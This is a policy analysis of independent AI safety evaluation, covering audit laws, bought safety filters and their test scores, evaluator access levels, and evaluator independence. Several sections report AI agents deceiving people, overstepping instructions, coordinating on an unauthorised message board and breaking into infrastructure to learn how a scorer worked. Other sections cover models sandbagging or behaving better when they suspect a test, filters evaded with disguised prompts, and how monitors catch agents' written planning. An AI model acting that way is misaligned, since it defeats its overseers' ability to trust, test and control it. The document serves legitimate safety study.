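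California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Anthropic welcomed the attention to independent evaluation.

### How the American measures compare

The table lists the Californian laws and proposals alongside CAISI's testing, the Illinois audit law, the White House accord and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

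| Measure | Who assesses | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing | Government staff | The developer agrees to government testing | Mainly the government | The developer decides whether to make changes |
| California's laws as signed | A registered auditor or verification organisation, if the developer wants one | The developer | The developer | The audit may count as evidence in a lawsuit |
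| California's expert proposals | A licensed verification organisation | Possibly the state | The developer, with a surcharge for public computing | The state could order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor | The developer | The developer | The developer publishes a summary of the audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, under its own published framework | Nobody, since the Act requires no outside audit | The developer | The state can seek penalties for breaches of the Act |
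| White House accord | An independent external auditor or evaluator | The company | The company | No legal consequence |

Of the measures already enacted, only the Illinois law requires a frontier developer to undergo an outside audit, but the developer still hires the auditor. The accord also provides for outside scrutiny, but it is voluntary, so a company could drop its auditor after a bad report without breaking any law. None of the enacted measures appears to let an assessor's finding stop a release by itself. A regulator or court would have to act, or the developer would have to decide against the release.

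Congress could replace this patchwork with a national rule. A federal bill, the Frontier Act, would write testing requirements into law. It has some support in both parties, and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote in September. A testing requirement alone would not satisfy those who want public control, because a developer could meet it while still choosing the tester, setting the pass mark and deciding what to do about the result.

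## Relying on mitigation tools that others built

The result of a risk assessment often depends on how well the model's safeguards work, and a developer can buy many of those safeguards from other companies. The Code, by Samwald and colleagues, allows this. Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations to be appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and has no rule about who makes them. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose. A specialist company's filter may well meet that standard when the developer's own filter does not.

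The developer still has to find out whether the tool is good enough for its own model. Independent tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a seller's figures aren't enough to determine this, since the same filter can do very well in one test and very badly in another.

### Applying the Code's questions to a bought filter

Appendix 3.3 of the Code requires signatories to test their safety mitigations, and to test them more thoroughly the more the acceptance decision depends on them. In the fictional Alder case, the decision depends on them heavily, because Alder could not have released Alder-1 without its filter and access limits. Suppose Alder bought that filter.

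Alder has to establish how far the filter works as planned. The seller will have tested it, but not on Alder-1's traffic, which is mostly code. Alder also has to choose the settings and check what happens if the filter crashes, because requests may reach the model unfiltered until it restarts.

Another question in the appendix is whether anyone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted the mitigation. With a bought tool, many of these failures will have happened at other customers, and Alder will probably not hear about them unless its contract obliges the seller to report them. The tool can also be deactivated inside Alder, much as one changed setting could take agents out of Anthropic's monitoring.

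Alder must then estimate how likely the filter's effectiveness is to change. Attackers learn ways around it, the seller may alter or discontinue it, and Alder will update its own model, which is the only one of these changes that Alder controls.

Alder's Model Report must describe every safety mitigation, how it meets Measure 5.1, and its limitations. Alder also has to keep a detailed description of its mitigations for at least ten years after release. Both are harder if the seller treats the filter's workings as a trade secret, so Alder should settle what the seller will disclose before signing the contract. It should also settle who pays if the filter fails.

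### What outside tools can and cannot replace

A safety filter is usually a small AI model that checks a user's message or the main model's answer and determines whether to block it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of such tools, describes them as controlling interactions without altering the model's weights, which is why an outside company can make one. Buying a filter can save a developer from building its own and collecting thousands of harmful examples to train it. But anyone who has the weights, whether published or stolen, can run the model without the filter. Measure 5.1 therefore requires developers to take their release strategy into account. It also counts offering tools to other companies as a mitigation, though how far a developer can rely on other companies for mitigation is a separate question.

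In refusal training, the developer trains the model further on examples until it tends to decline dangerous requests. This changes the weights, so only somebody who controls the weights can do it. Alder could hire a contractor, but the contractor would need access to the weights, and the Code's security appendix calls for background checks on contractors who might get such access before the model is released. Trained refusals stay in a stolen copy of the model, although further training can remove them.

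Filters and refusal training can also fail on different requests. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post about a 2025 test of filters, warns that a general-purpose model will often answer a question it has flagged as harmful. A bought filter could block that request, so it is a useful addition to refusal training, though a poor substitute for it.

Monitoring services look for patterns over time, so one that reads a whole session may notice an intrusion that an attacker has split into harmless-looking steps. The service can replace monitoring software and the staff who watch for alarms at night. Alder would still have to send it complete records and act on its findings, for example by suspending an account.

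Shared test suites save a developer from designing a general comparison of filters. The software behind *BELLS-O*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, can test hosted filters from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others, and a public leaderboard ranks the results. By default, the ranking gives equal weight to detection, false alarms, speed and cost. Equal weights may suit a shop's chatbot, but detection should count for much more if a model could help someone attack a hospital. Users can change the weights. Because filter makers can train on a public test, a developer also needs private ones.

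Companies already buy many of the measures in the Code's security appendix, such as encryption, software that detects intruders on staff computers, and simulated attacks. But a signatory must define which attackers it is defending against, and a security company cannot sensibly make that choice without knowing what the model can do.

### How filters perform in independent tests

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including dedicated filters and general-purpose models instructed to act as filters. None of the researchers works for a company that sells filters, and the UK AI Security Institute helped fund the project. For plain requests, they gave each of 24 systems 1,100 harmful prompts in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones, and ran the test five times. The table shows six of the dedicated filters. The Microsoft result comes from a single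 run, so it is only indicative.

| Filter | Harmful requests detected | Weapons requests detected | Cyber requests detected | Manipulation requests detected | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba), strict setting | 94.9% | 100% | 99% | 93% | 0% |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6% | 98% | 92% | 82% | 20.3% |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 74.1% | 88% | 90% | 38% | 2.3% |
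| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 70.4% | 77.4% | 86% | 50% | 2.0% |
| Microsoft Azure text filter | 52.9% | 51% | 7% | 26% | 1.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 18.3% | 58% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

A buyer who looked only at the overall scores would miss some large gaps. Microsoft's filter caught 7% of cyber requests but at least 90% of those involving hate speech, sexual content or self-harm, which suggests that Microsoft built it mainly for those three categories. It may work well for a discussion forum but be useless for Alder. Detection rates also depend on the settings a buyer chooses. Qwen3Guard's rate falls from 94.9% to 82.3% if the buyer lets through requests it labels "controversial".

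Even the best scores provide little information about systemic risk. The category names match three of the Code's four mandatory risks, but one cyber prompt is about spying through a smart home camera, and one manipulation prompt is about making one person feel inadequate. The Code covers large-scale cyber-attacks and the manipulation of whole populations. Waibl and colleagues left out loss of control, which they considered unsuitable for this kind of test, and did not cover long conversations, AI agents or real traffic. A filter could therefore catch 99% of their cyber requests and still be untested on a scenario like Alder's.

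When Waibl and colleagues disguised the requests, it also became harder to catch harmful ones without blocking harmless ones. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the disguised harmful prompts, but it also blocked 81.9% of harmless prompts in the same kinds of disguise. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, acting as a filter, caught 90.5% of the harmful prompts and blocked 15.9% of the harmless ones. With one kind of disguise, 17 of 19 systems caught less than half of the prompts.

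*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten freely available filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard, the best overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Every filter did worse on the new prompts, possibly because its makers had trained it on the public ones, though Young could not prove this.

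The drop may overstate the problem. The new set is small, its author wrote it to be difficult, and some of the prompts are ambiguous. One is a question about the process for accessing a vendor's database, which an honest supplier might also ask. Still, attackers write new prompts too, so the lower figure is probably closer to how well a filter would perform against them.

A filter's performance can vary widely by subject. ShieldGemma 2B caught 18.3% of the harmful requests in the table, but in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) it blocked more than 98% of dangerous medical questions and only 1.3% of harmless ones. That experiment tested the filter together with the model behind it, so the model may account for some of the blocking. The three figures in the title of *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) are measurements of the share of refusals credited to a filter that the filter actually caused.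 The experiment ran prompts on eight models with and without defences, a comparison any buyer could copy.

Results also go out of date quickly. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, found that simply asking a general-purpose model whether a request was harmful worked better than using commercial filters. A year later, the best dedicated filters matched general-purpose models on plain requests.

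None of these tests can show whether building a filter is better than buying one. Anthropic, for example, runs its own filters around its models but does not sell them separately, so Waibl and colleagues could not include them in the comparison.

### What a perfect test score can prove

Suppose Alder needs a filter for requests about biological weapons, and a seller reports that its product missed none of 300 harmful test requests. The upper 95% confidence bound on the product's true miss rate is still about 1%. At that rate, the chance of catching all 300 requests in independent tests would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. (Waibl and colleagues give a bound of 1.3% for the same result because they use a wider, two-sided interval.) If Alder receives 100,000 such requests, up to about 1,000 could pass.

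Alder then adds a backup filter from another company, which also misses 1% of harmful requests. If the two filters fail independently, the backup misses 1% of the 1,000 harmful requests that pass the seller's filter, and about 10 get through both. But the makers may have trained their filters on similar examples. If half of the 1,000 also pass the backup, 500 get through. Alder can't tell from the two separate scores which figure is closer to the truth, so it has to run the same requests through both filters.

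The 1% bound holds only if real requests resemble the test requests. If the seller tested blunt questions and real attackers phrase theirs carefully, the bound doesn't apply to the attackers' requests. Testing 3,000 blunt questions with no misses would lower the bound to about 0.1%, but still only for blunt questions.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing, somebody who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If a monitoring service suspended the account after five blocked attempts, the chance would be about 5% per account, though the attacker could open another. The model may also refuse a request that passes the filter. Alder therefore needs to know how often an attacker gets a useful answer from the whole system, but the seller's test measured only one part of it.

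### Whether developers should share the same tools

Shared tools are cheap. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, Qwen3Guard cost about 13 cents per 1,000 requests when it handled them one at a time and less than one cent in batches. On plain requests, dedicated filters were typically about five times as fast as general-purpose models, and the best filters caught as much. A developer with a small safety team would probably take a long time to build anything comparable.

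A seller with many customers can also learn from an attack on one of them and protect the rest. According to *RSafe* (2025), OpenAI trained its moderation tool partly on real traffic and updates it continuously, and the tool covers more than 40 languages. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) lists easy updating as a strength of outside filters, but says that fixed categories and limited training examples leave gaps, especially for subtle harms and content in several languages.

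The most serious drawback is that when several developers use the same filter, a method that defeats it may work on all their models at once. Buying from different sellers helps less than one might expect. In Young's test, at least seven of the ten filters misjudged each of 291 prompts. If their mistakes had been independent, their error rates on harmful prompts would imply only about 140 such prompts. Some of the ten came from the same maker, which probably explains part of the overlap. An in-house filter could have the same problem, since the developer might train it on the same public examples.

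The continuous updates that help customers can also invalidate their tests. Alder might test a hosted filter in June and find in August that the seller has changed its behaviour without notice. Early signs of such a change may be hard to see, because hosted filters such as Microsoft's and Amazon's give no score or confidence value with their decisions, as *Poly-Guard* (2025) notes. Alder could avoid unannounced changes by running a fixed version of a freely available filter on its own computers, but it would then have to install improvements itself.

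An outside filter may also work poorly on a new kind of model. Recent models write out their reasoning, which can contain dangerous material too. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 filters on prompts, reasoning and final answers. PolyGuard-8B did fairly well on prompts, missing 9.6% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagging 9.1% of the safe ones. But when the prompts were disguised in one particular way, it scored only 15% on judging the reasoning, on a measure that combines missed dangers with false alarms and where 100% is perfect. A developer that checked only the prompt results would have missed this weakness.

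Small developers have a strong case for buying a filter, because the realistic alternative is often a worse filter or none. The case is weaker for a model close to a dangerous threshold, where the harm from one failure could far outweigh the savings from buying. The developer of such a model has good reason to combine a bought filter with safeguards that work differently, such as refusal training and access limits.

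### What the buyer must test

Alder can hire outsiders to run the tests, but somebody has to run them on Alder's own model and product, which the seller has probably never seen. They should cover:

- Requests from Alder's own risk scenarios, in the languages its customers use and in sessions as long as theirs.
- Attacks on the filter by testers at least as skilled as the attackers in those scenarios. Alder may need the seller's permission for this. Young left commercial filters out because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing.
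- The model with the filter off and then on, to measure what the filter adds.
- All the safeguards together, to find out how often the same request gets past several of them.
- False alarms among honest customers. At a rate of 2%, a service with a million harmless requests a day would block 20,000 of them, and Alder's managers would soon want to loosen the filter.
- What happens during an outage, and who at Alder can change the settings or switch the filter off.
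- A private set of requests that Alder reruns after every update to the filter or the model, and also at regular intervals in case the seller changes something without telling it.

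## How much outside evaluators can find out

The three views on delegation differ first on whether an outsider can know enough to judge a model. That depends largely on access, which developers still mostly control. Evaluations typically happen when a company opts in or pays for them, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

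### What an evaluator sees at each depth

Suppose an evaluator asks Alder-1 to break into the mock hospital network and the model fails. It may lack the skill, its safeguards may have stopped it, or it may have held back on purpose. An evaluator with access only to the public interface can't tell which. The filter may block the request before it reaches the model, and limits on the number of requests may allow too few attempts for a reliable figure. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that testing the commercial product comes too late to influence the release.

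An evaluator given a version with fewer safeguards can switch off the filter and use a copy without refusal training. If Alder-1 still fails, the safeguards are not the reason, but the evaluator may have used poor prompts or tools. This kind of testing is also unreliable at finding backdoors (hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off).

The model's written reasoning can reveal whether it held back. Alder-1 might write that it has found a way in but will stop because the exercise looks like a test. The evaluator could then infer nothing about the model's skill from its failure.

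Some developers also let evaluators see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose that at one fixed point in the attack, Alder-1 issues a dangerous command once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who sees only the model's outputs needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once. With access to the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the command's likelihood from a single run by multiplying the probabilities of its words.

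Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while producing an answer. Researchers can build a probe, a tool that detects when the model represents its situation as a test, by comparing activations for prompts that look like tests with those for prompts that don't. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Anthropic examined its model Mythos Preview with probes and a tool that puts activations into words. It found unwritten suspicion of a test at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written suspicion. Probes make mistakes, so 6.5% is an estimate, but someone who read only the model's written reasoning would probably have missed most of the suspicion.

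An evaluator can't learn from any of this what Alder has done with the model. Alder's test records might show that Alder-1 broke in when it had different tools, or that the company reported only results with the safeguards on. Its staff might remember an incident that nobody wrote up. Charnock and colleagues report that in one earlier evaluation, METR had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. METR could have checked this itself if it had had the full transcripts.

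### The access levels proposed in January 2026

The January paper groups these kinds of access into three levels. The levels describe what access an evaluator gets to test one model's dangerous capabilities, whereas the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues grade how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Questions and answers, written reasoning, copies saved during training, and versions without refusals or filters | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, brief statements about internal tests, and how well the safeguards perform | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
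| AL2, "grey-box" | Also word probabilities, filter responses, and further training on the evaluator's data | Also detailed test methods and the settings of the model's tools | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Also activations, direct access to the filters, and further training towards any goal the evaluator defines | Also the make-up of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

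The Code requires "adequate" access for evaluators but does not say how much that is. Charnock and colleagues instead work from "appropriate", which the Code uses to qualify the access and information it lists. The Code defines that word to cover best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes. They match AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to the more innovative processes, and regard AL1 as the minimum for signatories.

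This interpretation comes from researchers, not the AI Office, and part of it is inference. For instance, the Code expressly provides for outsiders to get a version with the fewest safeguards after a model's release, and the paper reasons that providing one before release is about equally risky. It also warns that following best practice doesn't guarantee compliance.

Evaluators have often had less access than AL1. In 2025, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator appeared to have piloted white-box access to a closed model, although the paper considered AL2 clearly feasible for developers.

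The state of the art can change quickly. In May Apollo Research argued that tests for loss of control now require access to activations, which would move part of AL3 into the level the January paper calls the state of the art. It also wants outsiders to have access functionally equivalent to what the developer's own testers had, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from such a rule, but the argument for equal access is good. If Alder's staff have to suppress the model's suspicion to get a believable result, an outsider who can't do the same will get a less believable one.

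Even AL3 mostly concerns the model and documents about it, not live internal systems like the one where METR found the labelling flaw at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues wrote in their September design for embedded assessments that most outside evaluations had not included access to such systems.

### Keeping deeper access secure

Deeper access increases the risk of leaks and misuse. A skilled outsider can work out a model's size and parts of its design from the probabilities it assigns to words. A malicious evaluator could use a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests for a cyber-attack, and even an honest evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally pass know-how between them.

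Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) distinguishes between secrets that are valuable only in bulk and secrets that can be explained in a few sentences. Training data is valuable in bulk, so a developer can protect it by keeping the analysis on its own machines and limiting how much data leaves them. Network controls can't protect a training method that an evaluator could remember from a single sentence, so developers usually rely on confidentiality agreements. The difficulty of protecting short secrets may explain why Anthropic withholds model architecture even from METR's embedded team.

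The evaluator needs protection as well as the developer. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) look for security safeguards for remote evaluations that protect both evaluators and the developer's data. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of private test questions, which lose their value if the developer sees them and trains on them.

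Several technical answers exist, and they are not equally ready:

- Controlled interfaces let an evaluator read activations or retrain a copy while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Developers could use them now, along with accounts that expire, logs of everything the evaluator does, and work on the premises.
- Secure enclaves are sealed parts of a computer in which a private test can run on a private model without either side seeing the other's material. They still require all parties to be online at once.
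- Zero-knowledge proofs are mathematical proofs that a statement is true which reveal nothing else. A developer might use one to show that a published score came from a particular model without revealing its weights.

According to Charnock and colleagues, enclaves and proofs probably have to handle very large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them at scale. The choice of safeguards also depends on the kind of access. The British defence and security think tank RUSI (2026) consulted 39 experts to draw up a matrix of access types and their risks.

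For most of AL2, then, security concerns justify precautions but not refusing access. They are a stronger objection to remote white-box access and to sharing the short, valuable secrets that an evaluator of training methods would need.

### What a test of the finished model misses

Most outside testing happens shortly before release, on the version the developer plans to sell or one close to it. Such testing can miss risks that arise inside the company, and its results can be wrong if the model detects the test.

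The attack on Hugging Face shows the risk from internal use of models. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend as a product, so no test of a release candidate would have included it. Apollo Research likewise argued in September that tests of final versions could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development.

The attack also depended on how OpenAI had set up its systems. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all downloaded software through the same internal service, which was not designed to keep users apart. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that block cyber-attacks for that exercise. An evaluator could test GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that accounted for the other 5% of the agents, without learning any of this.

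A developer's training decisions can also make the finished model harder to judge. Alder might notice alarming passages in a model's reasoning and train the model on nicer-looking examples. Each correction may be sensible, but after twenty of them the model may have learned mainly to write reassuring reasoning. The final version would look clean, and only someone who knew about the corrections would have reason to doubt it.

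O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how models that recognise a test can exploit this by underperforming on tests of dangerous skills or by acting more cooperative than they are. Experiments by Apollo and OpenAI provide some of the best evidence that recognition changes behaviour. They found that suspecting a test made o3 behave better. Removing passages about possibly being in a test from the model's reasoning raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

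Based on this evidence, Apollo Research wants evaluators to assume that a model's recognition that it is being tested always affects tests done without deeper access. That is a sensible precaution for tests of deception, but less obviously right for tests of skill. A model that breaks into the network has shown that it can, whether or not it suspected a test, so only a failure is ambiguous.

Apollo proposes assessing the training run as well. Besides testing saved copies of the model, evaluators could inspect the training data and review how the developer responded to warning signs. Most of this could happen while training continues, so it need not delay a release. To limit what they reveal, developers could start by sharing an old training run, or only the data used between two consecutive copies that behave very differently.

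A finished model can hide a secret aim from evaluators only if it judges well when to act on it and its reasoning is too obscure for them to predict what it would do. Apollo thinks such an aim would probably be easier to spot earlier in training, but says it is very unsure. Nobody has yet seen one emerge in ordinary training, so the right test is still unknown.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed companies instead of a single finished model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how they used those models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR asked whether the AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

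METR measured the agents' ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. The agents completed some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse at strategy and stealth. To judge whether agents would attempt something harmful, METR collected incidents from public reports, its own tests, and private disclosures by the companies. Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they had taken egregious steps to gain lasting power.

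The evidence on monitoring was less even across companies, because METR's three-week test from the inside covered only Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes the researcher's job as imagining that he was an evil Claude. METR found that monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had read his notes and brainstorming. Current models have to do that kind of planning in writing, so METR concluded that these models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

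METR found that agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined shutdown. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. METR calls its own assessment the most rigorous independent one of its kind. A tester with only public access could hardly have reached these conclusions, because they concern unreleased models and the defences around them.

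METR relied partly on the companies' own statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, and on information they supplied about their monitoring. It could partly check the claim about training by testing how well the models did without written reasoning and how misleading that reasoning could be. But if one company had trained its model to write innocent-looking reasoning without disclosing it, METR would have trusted that company's monitoring too much. METR had no equivalent of the three weeks at Anthropic to correct its view of the other three companies.

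### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an incident that had already happened. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, and OpenAI set the period they would cover, 26 June to 13 July. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for data, but could not search the company's systems themselves.

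#### What more data changed

On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way can't show how many agents stayed out of the attack. After the investigators noted gaps in their draft, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the first set. It picked these by searching for any agent that had used the unauthorised message board where the agents coordinated.

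With the larger set, the investigators corrected at least one misunderstanding. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

The investigators could also test whether the data was complete. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the messages, although many transcripts were missing pieces. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had.

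The access showed that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board took part in the attack. It also revealed their apparent motive, since their raw reasoning indicated that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer for their exercise worked, not to steal the answers. That motive would have been very hard to establish from Hugging Face's records of the intrusion alone.

#### What the investigators could not check

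The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the activity. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not repeat the exercise with different instructions to find out what had caused the behaviour.

They also could not be certain that the records were intact. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had broken into more of its infrastructure and could have altered entries. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered any.

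Another weakness was that the volume of data led the investigators to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though other copies of that model had joined the attack. In one case, the model failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators caught this and several other errors, but they expected that more remained and could not rule out deliberate deception by the model.

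METR established a lot about what the agents did and why, but rather little about whether such an incident could happen again. The agreed scope left out much that a systemic-risk assessment would need: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how far the break-in went, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would be enough. METR also did not check OpenAI's own report on the incident.

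### What still rests on the developer's word

Outside evaluators have measured models' dangerous skills, broken their safeguards, found faults in a company's monitoring and reconstructed a complicated incident. These are substantial parts of the analysis the Code requires. The flaws METR found in Anthropic's monitoring are also evidence against the idea that only insiders know enough to do this analysis.

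Outside evaluators depend most on the developer when they need to know whether they have seen everything. METR could check this in the Hugging Face case by comparing two sets of records, the messages and the transcripts. An evaluator who receives only a folder of test results has nothing to compare it with, so if Alder left out its five worst results, the folder would still look complete.

Outside evaluators also still largely have to trust what a developer tells them about how it trained its model. METR's new work on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run may change that, but only for that run. Neither of METR's two investigations tried to estimate how much harm a model would do once released. In the hospital scenario, that estimate depends on Alder's customers and product plans, which an evaluator would have to ask Alder about.

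## Whether evaluators are independent enough and numerous enough

An evaluator who has seen everything still has to decide how to describe it, and many of those decisions could honestly go either way. Suppose Alder's newest model breaks into the mock hospital network 16% of the time with common hacking tools and 21% of the time with rare ones that only skilled criminals would have. Adding Alder's usual 12-point safety margin brings the first figure to 28%, under the company's 30% line, and the second to 33%, over it. An evaluator can make it much easier for Alder to release the model, without lying, by putting 16% in the summary and 21% in an appendix.

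### How a developer can influence a finding

Developers usually choose their own evaluators. Alder could ask three organisations how they would test the model and hire the one that planned to use common tools. It would then get the lower figure without pressuring anyone. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could effectively shop for the rating they wanted.

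According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), AI safety claims still rely entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select. This is slightly overstated, since METR has assessed models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series without either company's involvement. It could do so because anyone can download those models. Alder keeps its weights secret, so an evaluator it hadn't chosen could test only the public product.

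Payment threatens independence most when an evaluator depends on one client. If Alder provides 60% of an evaluator's income, losing the contract could close the business, whereas an evaluator with twenty similar clients could afford to lose one. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many assessors are small enough to be vulnerable in this way. They report that such incentives systematically bias findings in financial auditing towards what management wants. AI evaluators may be more exposed to this bias than accountants because they have fewer agreed rules about what counts as a correct result.

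An evaluator that takes no money from developers may still need their permission to test the next model. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". METR accepts no payment for its model assessments, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models, as METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* discloses. Any of them could make METR's work much harder by withdrawing that support.

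Developers can also influence what the public reads after testing ends. According to Tom's Guide, METR reviewed Claude Opus 5.5 in September under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR gave each company a private report, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used. In the Alder case, the company might ask the evaluator to remove its description of the rare tools because criminals could copy it. The request would be reasonable, but readers could not then judge whether the 21% deserved more attention than the 16%.

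Other business between an evaluator and a developer can have the same effect as a large fee. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them rather than upset a valuable client, and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions when Enron collapsed.

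Individual evaluators have interests of their own. Some used to work at AI companies and still hold shares they cannot yet sell. Others may hope to work for a company they are assessing. An evaluator who expects a job offer from Alder has a reason to choose the 16% even if her employer is completely independent.

It is hard to say how often any of this happens in AI, because nobody can count the findings that evaluators softened or left out. Outsiders do publish some findings that developers would rather not see. In November, for example, a group said that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, despite its chief executive's calls for a slowdown, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

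### The AI Office's proposed scores

The Code requires outside evaluators to be independent of the provider but gives no way to measure independence. The AI Office is developing one. On 15 July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

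The AI Office looks for evaluators with both knowledge of the field in question and skill in evaluating systemic risks. It also looks for independence from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants generally liked the proposal but raised concerns, and suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office replied at the workshop and in a written report published on 21 October.

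The report gives the AI Office's current views, which may change as the field develops. It creates no rules, so a provider would not break the law just by hiring an evaluator that scored badly on the report's criteria. But the AI Office judges whether providers comply, so a signatory that ignored the criteria might struggle to argue that its evaluator was independent and adequately qualified.

A score suits independence better than a yes-or-no test, because an evaluator that gets 5% of its income from Alder depends on it much less than one that gets 60%. But a single total could hide a serious weakness. Suppose the AI Office marked each quality out of ten and required a total of 11. An evaluator with 9 for qualifications and 2 for independence would pass, although Alder could largely control it. Setting a separate minimum for each quality would prevent this.

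The AI Office selected participants for their experience in evaluating models or their work on AI governance. They are the right people to ask because they know which criteria are practical. Some of them probably also work for organisations that the AI Office would later score, which gives them a reason to favour criteria their employers already meet.

The workshop on embedded evaluation planned for January 2027 may lead to more safeguards. The European Commission mentions cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators. It also asks how to give evaluators credit for confidential work, which matters because an organisation's most relevant experience may be work it cannot disclose.

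### The evaluators' own minimum conditions

Evaluators have proposed conditions of their own. More than 100 people, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an industry group, published on 18 September. They want every frontier developer to embed evaluators on at least these terms:

- **Independence.** Developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest.
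- **Several points of view.** Each developer should host more than one evaluation organisation, covering different risks, and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators should be able to describe their methods, access and terms, speak directly to the company's board, and publish their findings after a time-limited redaction process.
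- **Protection from retaliation.** Developers should not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should be confident that their funding will continue after one.
- **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments see, and should be able to talk to staff one to one.

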